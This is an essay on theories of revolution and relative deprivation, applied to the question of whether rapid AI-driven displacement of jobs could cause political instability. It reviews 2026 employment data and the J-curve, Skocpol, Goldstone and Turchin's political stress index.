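# What theories of revolution predict about political instability from rapid AI economic disruption

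## What counts as a revolution, and what AI is doing to jobs and incomes

Historians, sociologists, economists and political scientists have disagreed for generations about why people sometimes overthrow their governments but far more often put up with them. Some theories of revolution emphasise disappointed expectations, while others emphasise quarrels within the elite and the weakness of the state. Others hold that grievances are everywhere and that organisation determines who can act on them. Economists tend to treat revolt as a choice that depends on what people stand to gain or lose. Because these theories identify different causes, they also differ on what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) quickly took over a large share of paid work. Nobody has yet observed such an event, but researchers have a good deal of evidence on earlier economic shocks (sudden changes in incomes,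 prices or employment that the people affected did not cause) and about four years of data on AI and jobs.

### Kinds of upheaval

A revolution is the overthrow of a government through mass mobilisation to change political institutions or the social order. Mobilisation is the process by which people with a grievance gain the organisation and resources to act together. This definition excludes coups, in which a small group inside the state, usually army officers, seizes power without mass mobilisation. A civil war is an armed conflict between a state and an organised group inside it, and scholars usually apply the term once battle deaths reach 1,000 in a year. Riots are crowd violence against people or property with no plan to take power. Protests are mostly peaceful public gatherings where people press a demand. The word "unrest" covers riots, protests, general strikes and similar events.

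Real cases do not always fit one label, and people still argue about what to call the events in Egypt. Crowds drove President Hosni Mubarak from office in February 2011, but the army took over afterwards, and in 2013 it removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, during another round of mass protests.

The outcomes also differ greatly in frequency. In a large democracy, somebody is protesting on almost any day. Researchers have counted close to 500 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, about half of them successful. Roughly two new civil wars broke out worldwide each year in the second half of the twentieth century. The chance of a successful revolution in a given country in a given year is well under 1 percent, and revolutions that remade the class structure along with the government, as in France, Russia and China, are much rarer than that.

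This matters because a cause of riots need not be a cause of revolutions. If high bread prices double the number of riots in a country, but the army obeys its orders and clears the streets every time, then bread prices have a large effect on riots and none on revolutions. Similarly, the protests that spread across the Arab world within weeks in 2011 were much alike, so whatever caused them cannot by itself explain why they ended differently. Tunisia's president fled, Syria fell into civil war, and Morocco's king kept the throne after offering a new constitution.

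Much of the best statistical work concerns riots and protests, because these smaller events are common and researchers have thousands of them to compare. Applying those findings to revolutions requires a further argument, which is often missing.

### Four features of an economic shock

Economic shocks differ in how fast they come, how many people they hit, who loses, and who gains. Theories of revolution conflict partly because they emphasize different features of a shock.

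The Great Depression was fast and broad, leaving about a quarter of the American labour force out of work by 1933. British coal mining declined more slowly, from more than a million workers around 1920 to almost none a century later, and the losses fell on a few regions where whole towns depended on the pits. The speed of job losses determines how long workers and governments have to adjust, and how many people have a grievance depends on how many are affected. It also matters who loses work, because a laid-off lawyer and a laid-off farmhand have different contacts, savings and prior expectations of life.

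Economic gains can also cause conflict, though they are easier to overlook than losses. When oil prices rise, a government that owns the wells can spend the money to keep people content, but control of the government also becomes more worth fighting for. AI could create the same problem if its profits went to a few firms or to whoever could tax them.

### Jobs and pay in December 2026

ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI (software that produces text, code and images on request) to the general public, came out in November 2022. Four years later, the American labour market as a whole shows little sign of a shock. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). A month earlier, the rate had been below 4.5% for 61 months, longer than a well-known run of low unemployment in the late 1960s (Rainey, 2026, *Job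 Market Shows Signs of Strength as Hiring Picks Up*).

Payrolls looked weaker in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000. But monthly changes vary widely, from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

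The unemployment rate does make the job market look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force shrank by about a million over the year. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists 6.9 million unemployed. Adding that entire million to them, which is surely too many, would raise the rate only to about 4.6%.

Incomes have fared worse, though apparently not because of AI. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year to November, but inflation of about 3.7% meant the average hour of work bought slightly less. The best payroll study of AI and employment, discussed below, finds that employers in exposed occupations have adjusted by employing fewer young people and have mostly not changed base pay.

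One measure of displacement, the loss of jobs or job openings because machines do the work, is the number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 such layoffs since May 2023, with only about 1,200 in October 2026. The total averages some 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also sees gains, with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. But workers displaced from marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, where Goldman finds the losses, seldom move into construction.

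The count of 208,000 could be too high or too low. The French Treasury warns that firms sometimes use AI adoption as a cover for cuts made for other reasons. A tally of layoffs also misses the jobs that disappear when firms use AI to do the work of people who leave instead of replacing them.

For that reason, the shortfall in white-collar work is easier to see in the number of jobs than in the number of people who lost one. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, rank occupations by how much of their work a language model could do. The most exposed jobs are more likely than others to require a degree. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew, but by about 4%, compared with about 6% for all workers in the sample. October's payroll figures also fit continued growth, since professional and business services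 added 70,000 jobs that month.

### Young workers in three countries

The averages conceal a different result for one group of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, economists at Stanford, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of employers month by month from January 2021 to June 2026. These employers had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at any time. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the language model GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in each job, and then compared age groups.

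Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap came from hiring rather than firing, as separations (workers leaving or losing a job) fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

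The paper presents its findings as descriptive, so they don't establish how much of the decline AI caused. The strongest evidence for AI's role is that the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while jobs where AI mainly assists the worker have held steady or grown. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But exposed and unexposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The relative fall for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves it to about 9. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

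That last result is hard to interpret. Graduates may have been hurt by something other than AI, such as a general slump in hiring that hurts newcomers most. But language models are also good at reproducing book learning, so controlling for education may remove part of the effect of AI itself. A similar divergence appears in jobs that need no degree, which is some evidence that a slump in graduate hiring is not the full explanation.

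French evidence supports the same conclusion. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, combined administrative records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of how firms use AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, and the exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year. But departures also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

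Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or pushed people out of work, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The analysis used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026. The monthly hiring rate for ages 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs most open to replacement. If AI were the main cause of the decline, one would expect the reverse. Hiring for coding-heavy jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and co-author Tahsin Mehdi suspects that firms hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

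None of the three studies finds a wave of dismissals, but they disagree about whether hiring fell further where AI can do the work. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. An age band that starts at 15 includes many students with part-time jobs in shops and restaurants, whereas the Stanford sample contains only full-time workers, leans towards large firms and over-represents exposed occupations. In their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Canada also faced tariffs and large swings in immigration. Researchers disagree about Canada too. The Bank of Canada finds that the risk of unemployment has risen since 2019 for workers in highly exposed jobs. It attributes the rise to greater difficulty in finding work,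 and finds hardly any difference in how often people leave or lose a job.

Older workers lose out too. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, among people who had lost their jobs, Goldman's analysts found that workers aged 35 and over were hurt most, with their search for a new job lasting about five weeks longer. Young graduates are more likely never to be hired, while older employees are more likely to keep their jobs but suffer more if they lose them.

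### Telling causes from coincidences

Research on revolt faces the same problem as the Stanford study. Poor countries have more civil wars, but civil wars also make countries poor, and bad government may cause both. Researchers often use two methods to get around this problem.

A natural experiment compares people affected by a change outside their control, such as a drought or a lottery, with people who were not affected. If the two groups were alike beforehand, the change probably caused any later difference between them.

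An instrumental variable is a third quantity that shifts the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. For example, rainfall might shift farm incomes without otherwise affecting war. The researcher then uses only the variation in incomes that rainfall accounts for, and checks whether war varies with it.

Both methods give valid results only if their assumptions hold. Rain, for example, can also affect war by washing out the roads that an army needs. A clean natural experiment on AI and jobs is still hard to find. One could compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, but firms choose whether to adopt it, and those that do may have been growing or shrinking for other reasons.

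### The shock that forecasters expect

Forecasters think AI could displace far more jobs than the data show so far. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Goldman raised its estimate of the share of American jobs that generative AI could displace to over 9%, or about 15 million. That is roughly seventy times the number of layoffs that companies have so far blamed on AI. To give a sense of scale, if all 15 million people lost their jobs at once and found no other work, unemployment would reach nearly 13%, about half its 1933 level. Goldman does not predict this, and most displaced workers eventually find other work. Any such forecast also extrapolates from what AI could do to what employers will do with it.

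The timing is more doubtful. Goldman expects the current "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026). Goldman's Joseph Briggs has found that companies tend to delay automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). If Briggs is right, several calm years would be weak evidence that the calm will last. Firms could spend those years learning which jobs they can do without, then cut them together in the next recession.

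The possibilities range between two scenarios. In the first, slow displacement, AI takes over work across several decades. Employers shrink mostly by not replacing people who retire or resign, newcomers train for other work, and the losses in any one year are small. If 15 million jobs disappeared over 25 years, the loss would average 50,000 a month, which would be hard to notice among ordinary US layoffs. The present data look most like this scenario, except that the losses already fall heavily on people at the start of their careers.

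In the fast-displacement scenario, AI replaces a large part of the educated workforce within a few years. Losing the same 15 million jobs over three years would mean more than 400,000 a month, enough to raise total layoffs by about a quarter. The people losing work would be programmers, analysts, junior lawyers and administrators, many of them with debts and plans that assumed a professional salary. They would live mostly in large cities, and many would be looking for the same few remaining jobs at once. The gains would go first to the owners of AI systems and to firms with smaller wage bills, and would reach everyone else only through lower prices, new kinds of work or taxes.

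## The view that revolutions follow disappointed expectations

One family of theories holds that people revolt when life falls short of what they have come to expect, rather than when it is at its worst. They can be disappointed in this way while still better off than their parents were. On this view, an economic loss that is harmless in one country could be dangerous in another where people had expected more.

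### Tocqueville's paradox

The classic version comes from the French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville, in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789* (1856). Tocqueville thought France grew richer at least as fast in the twenty years before the revolution as in any period after it. The English traveller Arthur Young estimated that French trade had doubled in that time. Tax collectors had become less brutal and Louis XVI spent more on relief for the poor, but public hatred of the country's institutions still grew.

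Tocqueville also compared regions. Around Paris, forced labour had disappeared long before 1789, and officials assessed the main direct tax, the taille, in public, with the taxpayers present. That region became a centre of the revolution. The old institutions had changed least near the mouth of the Loire, in Poitou and in Brittany, where people later fought hardest against the revolution. Tocqueville concluded that the French found their position "the more intolerable the better it became".

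On this view, a bad government is in most danger when it starts to reform. People put up with a hardship as long as they think it is inevitable. Once the government removes some abuses, they see that it could remove the others, and they resent those more than before.

Tocqueville also blamed the state's finances, an explanation people quote less often. The French state was borrowing heavily and paying late, and by 1789 it owed nearly 600 million francs. Growth had led many more families to lend to the government or work for it, so its financial mismanagement now hurt them personally. Investors, traders and manufacturers usually dislike political upheaval, but this time they were the most eager for change.

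The regional comparison is weaker than it looks. Paris differed from Brittany in many ways besides its taxes, including its huge population that had to buy its bread. The peasants of the west rebelled in 1793, after the revolutionary government had reorganised their church and demanded conscripts, and they might have done so however the old monarchy had treated them. The harvest of 1788 also failed, and bread was very expensive by the summer of 1789. France may therefore fit a different theory, that revolutions happen when a period of improvement is followed by a reversal.

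### The J-curve

The political scientist James Davies argued in *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962) that revolution is most likely when a long rise in living standards ends in a short, sharp fall. Karl Marx had expected workers to revolt as their misery deepened, while Tocqueville had linked revolt to improving conditions. Davies thought each had described half of the process. During the good years, people come to expect continued improvement. When conditions worsen, their expectations keep rising for a while, which widens the gap between what they expect and what they have. Davies called this pattern the J-curve because a graph of living standards looks like an upside-down J.

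Davies relied on three main cases. In Rhode Island, textile mills brought decades of growth before a slump in the later 1830s, and the state still largely restricted voting to landowners. In 1842 supporters of Thomas Dorr elected a rival government and tried to seize the arsenal in Providence, but their cannon failed to fire. In Russia, four decades of legal reform and industrial growth followed the end of serfdom in 1861. Davies dated the reversal from 1905, when troops shot petitioners in St Petersburg and Russia lost a war to Japan. The First World War then brought hunger and enormous losses, and the monarchy fell in 1917. In Egypt, hopes rose after independence in 1922, and Allied troops created many jobs during the Second World War. Those jobs disappeared when the troops left, and the army lost the 1948 war against Israel. Cotton prices then collapsed shortly before a group of officers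 overthrew King Farouk in 1952.

Mass mobilisation brought down a government in only one of the three cases, Russia. Dorr's Rebellion failed, although Rhode Island soon widened the vote. In Egypt, Farouk fell to a coup, although the officers later broke up the great estates. It is also unclear when Russia's decline began. Russian industry grew quickly again from about 1909 to 1913, so one could date the decline from 1905 or from 1914, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

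### Gurr's three patterns

Ted Robert Gurr, another American political scientist, built a more general theory in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). Its central idea is relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. To explain why this gap can lead to violence, Gurr drew on the work of a Yale group led by John Dollard, which had argued in 1939 that frustration tends to produce aggression. The gap depends on perception, so very poor people who think their poverty is normal may feel less deprived than well-paid people who think they are entitled to more.

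Who feels deprived affects what kind of violence follows. Gurr expected riots and other loosely organised turmoil when mainly ordinary people feel deprived, and conspiracies such as coups when mainly the elite do. Revolution and civil war become likely when both groups feel deprived at once.

Gurr described three ways the gap can open. In the invented example below, three people each start with an income of 100. "Expected" means the income each feels entitled to, and actual income stands in for what each thinks they can get.

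| Year | Decremental: expected | Decremental: actual | Aspirational: expected | Aspirational: actual | Progressive: expected | Progressive: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 106 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 4 | 100 | 95 | 112 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 100 | 85 | 118 | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| 8 | 100 | 75 | 124 | 100 | 140 | 125 |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 130 | 100 | 150 | 120 |

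In decremental deprivation, income falls while expectations stay the same. In aspirational deprivation, expectations rise while income stays the same. Progressive deprivation is Davies's J-curve, in which both rise together until income starts to fall. All three people end with a gap of 30 between expectations and income, although the first has lost 30% of their income, the second has lost nothing, and the third is 20% richer than at the start. Income statistics alone would show a problem only in the first case, or perhaps in the last few years of the third.

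### What the tests found

*A Causal Model of Civil Strife* (Gurr, 1968), an early large test of this view, compared 114 countries and territories by the scale of their riots, plots and rebellions in the early 1960s. Gurr's measures of deprivation included discrimination, worsening economic trends and new political restrictions. These measures, together with those of the government's legitimacy, its coercive power and how easily rebels could operate, accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in strife. That is a close fit for social science, but how easily rebels could operate, which Gurr judged from factors such as terrain and foreign support, was a better predictor than deprivation. Gurr also inferred deprivation from conditions in each country, without asking people what they felt entitled to.

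In *Hardship and Collective Violence in France*, David Snyder and Charles Tilly (1972) examined whether violence rises in a country when conditions there get worse, which a comparison between countries cannot show. They counted violent disturbances in each year from 1830 to 1960 and compared them with food prices, the prices of manufactured goods and industrial production. Neither hardship nor a shortfall from earlier trends predicted the violence. Repression and political contests predicted it better, which fits Tilly's view that violence grows out of organised struggles for power.

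Davies replied that yearly national figures that combined every kind of disorder could not test a theory of revolutions. This objection has some force, since France had only a handful of revolutions in those 130 years. But as Snyder and Tilly pointed out, Davies had already applied the J-curve to student protests, draft riots and the Pullman railway strike. Evidence from such events can therefore also count against the theory.

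Davies had also applied his theory to the riots in Black neighbourhoods of American cities in the 1960s. He divided average family income by average years of schooling, and tracked the result for nonwhite Americans as a percentage of the figure for the whole population. It rose from 57.5% in 1940 to about 86%, then dropped to about 74%. The drop came around a decade before the riots, which counts against the theory. Davies answered that the frustration turned into aggression only after violence in the South years later.

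In *The J-Curve Theory and the Black Urban Riots*, Miller, Bolce and Halligan (1977) tested the claim with national surveys taken every two years from 1956 to 1968. The surveys asked people whether their finances had improved over the past year and whether they expected them to improve. If the J-curve explained the riots, which were mostly northern, the share of northern Black respondents reporting improvement should have grown until 1964 and shrunk afterwards. The share was 33% in 1956, 21% in 1958, 46% in 1960, 21% in 1962, 44% in 1964, 33% in 1966 and 32% in 1968. Among northern whites it stayed between 34% and 39%, except in 1964, when it reached 48%.

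Miller and colleagues rejected the J-curve and suggested that repeated ups and downs, and the uncertainty that came with them, might have made riots more likely, but they could not connect the ups and downs to the violence either. Their samples of northern Black respondents were small, from 52 to 184 people. Chance could move a figure based on 80 people by about ten points in either direction, so the surveys can't show for certain whether the drop after 1964 was real. The swing up to 46% and back is too big to dismiss as chance.

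In 1964, 72% of northern Black respondents expected their finances to improve, but only 37% did in 1966 and 27% in 1968. This decline is hard to reconcile with Davies's theory, in which the gap widens because expectations keep rising while reality falls. It may fit Gurr's theory, because someone who stops expecting a better job but still feels entitled to one has become more deprived in Gurr's sense. However, the questions that Miller and colleagues analysed did not cover what people felt entitled to, and the riots themselves may have caused some of the decline.

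Newer studies come closer to separating cause from coincidence. Healy, Kosec and Mo (2017) tested Tocqueville's argument with a survey experiment in Pakistan, reported in *Economic Development, Mobility, and Political Discontent*. They subtly led some respondents to feel poorer, others to see Pakistan as a place where people can get ahead, and others to do both. Political discontent rose when people felt that they were doing badly in a society where others could move up. This is good evidence for the psychological part of the theory but much weaker evidence about revolution, because people can express discontent in an interview without taking the risks of revolt.

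Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, compared disturbances among Russian serfs, whom the tsar freed in 1861, with disturbances among other peasants, whose reforms came at different times. Unrest rose steeply among the former serfs. They attribute this to disappointment with the terms of the reform and to landlords' power over how it was carried out. This supports Tocqueville, though it suggests that reform is dangerous mainly when it raises hopes and then fails to meet them. Gurr (2011), in *Why Men Rebel Redux*, holds that governments that respond to discontent with reform are seldom targets of rebellion. Both views could be right if most reforms deliver more than Russia's did.

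### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that researchers seldom measure expectations. They usually measure incomes or prices and assume that expectations followed. Miller and colleagues found that this assumption can be badly wrong. When they rebuilt Davies's index from individual survey answers, Black respondents scored slightly higher than whites in four of the seven surveys. The index divides income by schooling, so it can give high scores to poor people with little schooling. Better measures of income also often failed to match how people said they were doing.

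Defenders can fairly reply that this is a fault in the data and doesn't show the theory is false. In 2012 the psychologist Heather Smith and colleagues pooled 210 studies of relative deprivation and found that its effects were often weak and inconsistent. The effects were stronger when researchers had measured resentment directly, and when the deprivation and the response were both personal or both collective. People who think their group has been cheated are more likely to join a protest than people who think they have personally been unlucky, who may become depressed instead.

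Another problem is that Davies chose cases in which an uprising or coup had occurred. Almost every country has had a period of growth followed by a downturn, so a historian who knows when the revolution happened can usually find a reversal shortly before it. To learn whether reversals cause revolutions, one also has to look at the many reversals that didn't lead to revolution. The United States had no revolution in the 1930s, although the Depression followed a long period of rising living standards. Greece lost about a quarter of its output between 2008 and 2013, after decades of growth, and had riots, huge protests and new governments, but no revolution.

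Davies knew about the American case and attributed the calm to the federal government's vigorous efforts to end the slump from 1933. That is plausible, but it means the J-curve must be combined with a theory of how governments respond. Otherwise, anyone can explain away a failed prediction by saying that the government must have done enough.

A better defence is to treat the theory as a claim about probability. Suppose a sharp reversal triples the chance of revolution in a given year, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The theory would then be right, even though more than 99% of reversals would still pass without a revolution that year. But this would be hard to confirm, because reliably distinguishing the two rates would take roughly 4,000 country-years with a sharp reversal and as many without one, and there have not been that many sharp reversals.

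The encyclopedia entry *Relative Deprivation* names the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler and the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin among the critics who doubt that deprivation is the main motive for rebellion. If resentment is common everywhere, it cannot explain why rebellion is rare. Gurr has conceded part of this. He now thinks it was a mistake to treat violent protesters as non-rational, and he accepts that the way people are organised is the immediate source of political action. But he faults Tilly for neglecting how grievances shape the process of organising. This seems right to me as far as it goes, though it makes disappointed expectations only one of the conditions for revolt, and others may be rarer.

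### Two paths for AI

The J-curve theory applies most clearly to the fast-displacement scenario, in which professionals lose work within a few years. For example, a programmer who earns 100 and assumes that past raises of 5% a year will continue expects to earn about 128 after five years. If AI pushes the salary down to 80, the gap between expectation and reality is 48. A clerk whose pay has been flat at 100 expects it to stay there, so the same drop to 80 leaves a gap of only 20. The theory therefore predicts more than twice as much deprivation for the programmer from the same loss. It also predicts less anger if the change takes decades, because people have time to lower their expectations.

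So far, the employment gap in the Stanford payroll study affects young workers, many of whom have lost no income because they never got the job. Their position is closer to aspirational deprivation, since their expectations came from their degrees and from the careers of people a few years older. (In Peter Turchin's separate theory, they would be possible recruits to a frustrated elite.) Whether they protest may depend on whom they blame. A graduate who gets no replies to job applications can easily see it as a personal failure, but if employers openly attributed mass layoffs to AI, thousands of people would have the same explanation on the same day.

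On the other path, expectations rise but incomes do not, as in the aspirational columns of the table. This could happen if companies and politicians promise abundance from AI and the profits are plainly visible, but most people's pay hardly changes. By Tocqueville's argument, old hardships would also become harder to bear. People may accept long hours and unaffordable medical care while they believe that society cannot do better. If AI makes it obvious that society could, they may start to believe that someone is choosing to leave those conditions in place.

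On this view, a scheme to share the gains from AI should reduce unrest if it delivers what people expect. But a scheme that the government promotes heavily and then delays or limits to a few groups could cause more anger than having no scheme, much as emancipation did in Russia.

Testing these predictions would require surveys that ask the same people, before and during the disruption, what they feel entitled to, what they think they can get and what they would do about the gap. Researchers would also have to decide in advance how large a gap counts and when the fall begins, so that they could not fit the curve to events afterwards. Evidence against the theory would include AI cutting the incomes of people with high expectations without making them more ready to protest than people who had lost as much but expected little. Unrest mainly in places where the gap had not widened would also count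 against it. Continued calm while most workers keep their jobs would be very weak evidence either way, because the theory does not predict upheaval in those conditions.

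## The view that revolutions need divided elites and a weakened state

Disappointment is common, but few governments fall because of it. Another family of theories explains this by arguing that an angry population brings down a government only when the state is running out of money or soldiers and powerful people have stopped defending it.

Jack Goldstone's *A review essay on End Times* (2023) illustrates this view with three former Soviet countries that had huge protests: Russia in 2011, Ukraine in 2014 and Belarus in 2020. In Russia and Belarus, the army and officials stayed loyal, and the protests died out within a year. In Ukraine, some of the richest businessmen and leading members of parliament changed sides, and President Viktor Yanukovych fled. The comparison is suggestive, but divisions in an elite are much easier to see after the government has fallen, so a fair test would have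 to measure them beforehand.

### Skocpol on the crisis of the state

In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), a comparison of France, Russia and China, the American sociologist Theda Skocpol made the best-known case for starting with the state when explaining revolutions. She thought historians paid too much attention to what revolutionaries wanted. In all three countries, the old government was breaking down before any revolutionary party could overthrow it.

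The breakdown usually began with competition from other states. A state whose rivals are richer or better organised needs more money for its army, so it has to tax the privileged or reform the economy they live off. If landowners are strong enough to block this, the state's administration and army start to fail. Peasants can then revolt if their villages are used to acting together without a landlord's supervision.

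France fits this sequence best. The crown borrowed heavily to help the American colonists defeat Britain, and by 1788 interest and repayments made up about half of its spending. Nobles and judges refused new taxes and pressed the king to call the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614. While the politicians argued in the summer of 1789, peasants attacked manor houses across the country. In Russia the nobility was too weak to block the tsar, but the First World War wore out the army. In China the provincial gentry abandoned the Qing dynasty in 1911, but the peasant revolution came decades later, after the Communist Party had organised the villages. Skocpol also studied Prussia and Japan, which faced similar foreign pressure but avoided social revolution because their officials pushed reforms through.

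The theory rests on only five countries, and Iran soon became a difficult case for it. The shah had oil money and a large, undefeated army, but mass demonstrations and strikes brought him down in 1979. A few years later, Skocpol accepted that Iranians had deliberately made their revolution. A state crisis may therefore be a common route to revolution but not the only one.

If Skocpol is right about the common route to revolution, job losses from AI would cause one only if they also damaged the state's finances or its control of the army, or set the government against people who could obstruct it.

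### Goldstone's three strains

Skocpol's theory doesn't explain why so many states had crises at about the same time. England, the Ottoman Empire and Ming China all had major crises in the mid-seventeenth century, and another wave hit Europe between 1789 and 1848. In *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), Goldstone argued that population growth was the underlying cause of both waves.

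England's population roughly doubled between the early sixteenth century and 1640, which pushed up food prices. The crown's costs rose with prices, but much of its income came from rents and taxes that stayed fixed for years, so it fell into debt. More sons of gentlemen survived to adulthood, and farmers and merchants who had profited from high prices bought their way into the gentry. All of them wanted offices and honours, but the number of these grew more slowly. Wages fell behind prices, and landless young people moved to the towns, where crowds form easily. Population growth was therefore weakening the state, dividing the elite and impoverishing ordinary people at the same time. Most of the upheavals stopped when population growth did, in the later seventeenth century.

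Rich countries today have slow-growing or shrinking populations, so the theory applies to AI only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for wages, because software that does office work resembles a sudden increase in people willing to do it cheaply and could push wages down in the same way. But software does not buy food, so it would not raise the cost of living as extra people did in 1600, and it would not add to the crowds in the streets.

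Goldstone has since put more weight on how elites behave. In Goldstone and Turchin's *Welcome To The ‘Turbulent Twenties’* (2020), elites respond to a surplus of labour by keeping more of the gains, reserving places at the best universities for their own children and resisting taxes. Each response increases the danger, but elites can also choose differently. In Britain, after years of protest and repression, Parliament gave the new factory cities representation in 1832, and the country avoided the revolutions that swept the continent in 1848. Goldstone and Turchin treat Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s as a similar escape. They also acknowledge that their instability indicators did not rise during the Great Depression, although one would expect so severe a collapse to raise them.

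### Turchin's index

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who took up the mathematical study of history, turned this theory into equations. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, adapts an index that Goldstone had devised for seventeenth-century England. It multiplies three components:

Political stress index = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

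Mass mobilisation potential stands for pressure from ordinary people. It is the inverse of the relative wage (a worker's wage divided by GDP per head), multiplied by the share of the population living in cities and the share aged 20 to 29. It rises when wages lag behind output, people move to cities or young adults make up more of the population.

Elite mobilisation potential represents competition among elites. It equals the number of elites per government job divided by relative elite income (average elite income divided by GDP per head). Turchin uses "elite overproduction" to mean that more people hold or want elite positions than there are positions. Some of those who miss out turn against the system, and he calls them counter-elites.

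State fiscal distress is public debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the level of public distrust in the state.

Multiplying the components has very different consequences from adding them. Suppose that each component equals 1 in a calm country:

| Country | Mass | Elite | State | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Severe elite competition only | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
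| Moderate strain everywhere | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Angry public and elites, but a solvent and trusted state | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.1 |

By the sum, the second and third countries are equally unstable, but the product is twice as high in the one where the strains coincide. The last country has the highest sum but nearly the lowest product, because a strong state cancels most of the pressure. With a product, the same shock is also more dangerous in a country already under strain. If AI raised the elite component by 50%, the product would rise by 0.5 in the calm country and by 4 in the country with moderate strain everywhere.

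Multiplying the index's components reflects the idea that a revolution needs several things to go wrong at once, but Turchin assumes this formula and does not derive it from evidence. The index also has no natural units, so only changes in it are meaningful, and no particular value marks the point at which a government falls.

### How well the index works

Turchin applied the index to the decades before the American Civil War. In the model, people left the overcrowded countryside for the cities, wages fell relative to output from about 1820, and cheap labour made many employers rich. The index stayed low until 1840 and rose sharply in the 1850s. But Turchin calculated the number of elites from the model's equations rather than counting actual people. He also held the state component constant because the United States had no fiscal crisis at the time, so the deadliest conflict in American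 history broke out without one of the three strains. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, adds that in Turchin's own data, riots and similar events in the northern states peaked around 1825 to 1835, long before the index rose.

For the modern United States, the equations imply that elites roughly tripled as a share of the population after 1980. Turchin checked this against several real trends. The share of households worth more than $1 million (in 1995 dollars) rose from 2.9% in 1983 to 6.3% in 2007. The number of candidates for Congress rose from 1,424 in 2000 to 2,205 in 2010, then fell to 1,962 in 2012. These figures suggest more competition at the top, although wealthy candidates who lose a primary are still wealthy.

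*Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2024) applied the index to Poland and found that it climbed through the 1970s and 1980s and peaked around the fall of communism, an apparent success. But the equations also implied that elites made up 93% of the population in the 1990s. The elite component had grown almost 200-fold since 1950 while the mass component hardly changed, even though Solidarity, a trade union with millions of members, led the opposition. Part of the problem is that the formula counts elite numbers twice, once directly and once through the average elite income, which falls as elites become more numerous. When Stachowiak and Pasek replaced the simulated elites with actual labour-market data for recent decades, the large swings disappeared. They suggest that the elite variable may be tracking resentment that builds up over years of low wages. If so, the index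 would be closer to theories of disappointed expectations than its inventor intended.

Another weakness of the index is that it measures the condition of ordinary people by the wages of those who have jobs. American real wages grew between 1929 and 1941, helped by falling prices, so by this measure workers gained ground during the Depression. An AI shock that put millions of people out of work but didn't change everyone else's pay could be just as hard to detect with the index.

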